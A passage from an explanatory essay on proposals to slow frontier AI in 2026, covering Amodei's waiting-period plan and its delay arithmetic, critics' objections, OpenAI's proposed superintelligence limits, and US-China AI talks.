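- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
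- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit the model to testing that could lead the government to block it, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet higher safety standards before moving to higher levels of capability. The most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During this period, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new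 model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

The cost of waiting depends on how useful the new model would have been. A developer can carry on with its older models in the meantime. If the new model does research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days sets the work back by

W × (1 − 1/s)

When the new model is only 10% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over one day. When it is ten times faster, the same wait delays research by almost 13 days. The rule therefore has little effect in ordinary conditions and slows research most during runaway self-improvement, as Amodei intends. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

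Amodei has clearly changed his mind about slowing AI, but not about stopping it. In November he still rejected a halt or a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. His September explanation for coming round to slowing is incomplete. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. That explains why he once thought extra time would be useless, but in January he had objected that slowing was impossible. The new dangers he describes are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't show that it has become easier to arrange.

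His proposals have changed less than his language. In January he had already suggested that democracies use chip controls to gain a few years in which to build AI more carefully. He still relies on that lead over China, and he supports three bills to tighten the controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would make exported chips report their location. He has added a mechanism for inspection and some commitments by his own company.

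### Is it too little?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks that the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He assumes that Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to somebody driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop.

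Häggström calls his figure generous because it assumes that all other progress stops during the waits. The same calculation gives a longer delay under the law Amodei wants, since six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 360 and 540 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. The waiting period he is asking Congress for might supply most of that time, but the one he has adopted can't.

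Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. This is one side of a current argument about whether safety-minded developers should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In November, the writer Scott Alexander argued against stopping unilaterally, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied. Nobody has tried it. The calculation about leads suggests that stopping alone would gain little time directly, so its value would depend on whether the shock persuaded governments to act.

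Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would constrain developers much. He asks who would judge the risk assessments, and expects that a company determined to satisfy the letter of the law could do so without changing much. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another for its own use. He also thinks that developers have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. That access is important because confirming the 14-day wait requires somebody inside the company who can see what each model is doing.

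Others object to regulating models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably tell whether a model will become dangerous, so an approval system could end up endorsing reckless companies (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

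Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not trust him to fight for them. He says that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and promised to make passing his proposals one of his top priorities. Anthropic's lobbying in the next Congress will show whether he was sincere in that promise.

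### Does it favour the companies already in front?

Many critics suspect that Anthropic's plan would benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that only companies with many lawyers could comply with rules for frontier developers, so the leaders would write the rules and shut others out. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* made a similar point in June, observing that a company earning billions of dollars would keep its revenue during a pause. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 9% on the day Amodei published his November essay. Tech Trenches cautions that an index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

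The objection is strong against audits and risk assessments, which cost a small developer proportionally more. If the law covered only the largest training runs, a start-up would avoid most of the burden until it tried to catch up, then face it all at once. The waiting period, by contrast, applies to whoever has just trained the most capable model, so it holds back the leader while a company behind it can keep going. A business that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for that rule.

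OpenAI's answer would impose less on everyone. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never create superintelligence than create it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. This is remarkable from Altman, who proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, because it treats superintelligence as something people can choose not to build. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments should play.

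### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift when the new Congress meets in January 2027, as calls for restrictions grow. President Trump, who has vowed not to "stifle" AI, could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. So a law that slows AI before 2029 would probably need either Trump's agreement or substantial Republican support.

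Amodei's plan also depends on China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, coordination among democracies can't be enough. It calls for a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. These would answer China's likely complaint that the United States wants to make the rules while keeping the chips. But they would take years to negotiate, and the American government opposes global regulation of AI.

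The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council calling it an "AI" one. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

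After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Another meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of these agreements limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre, so they do not slow AI. They may still make a later limit easier to reach, since governments that share testing methods can begin to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they agreed to ban most nuclear tests, but they had already been negotiating a ban for almost five years.
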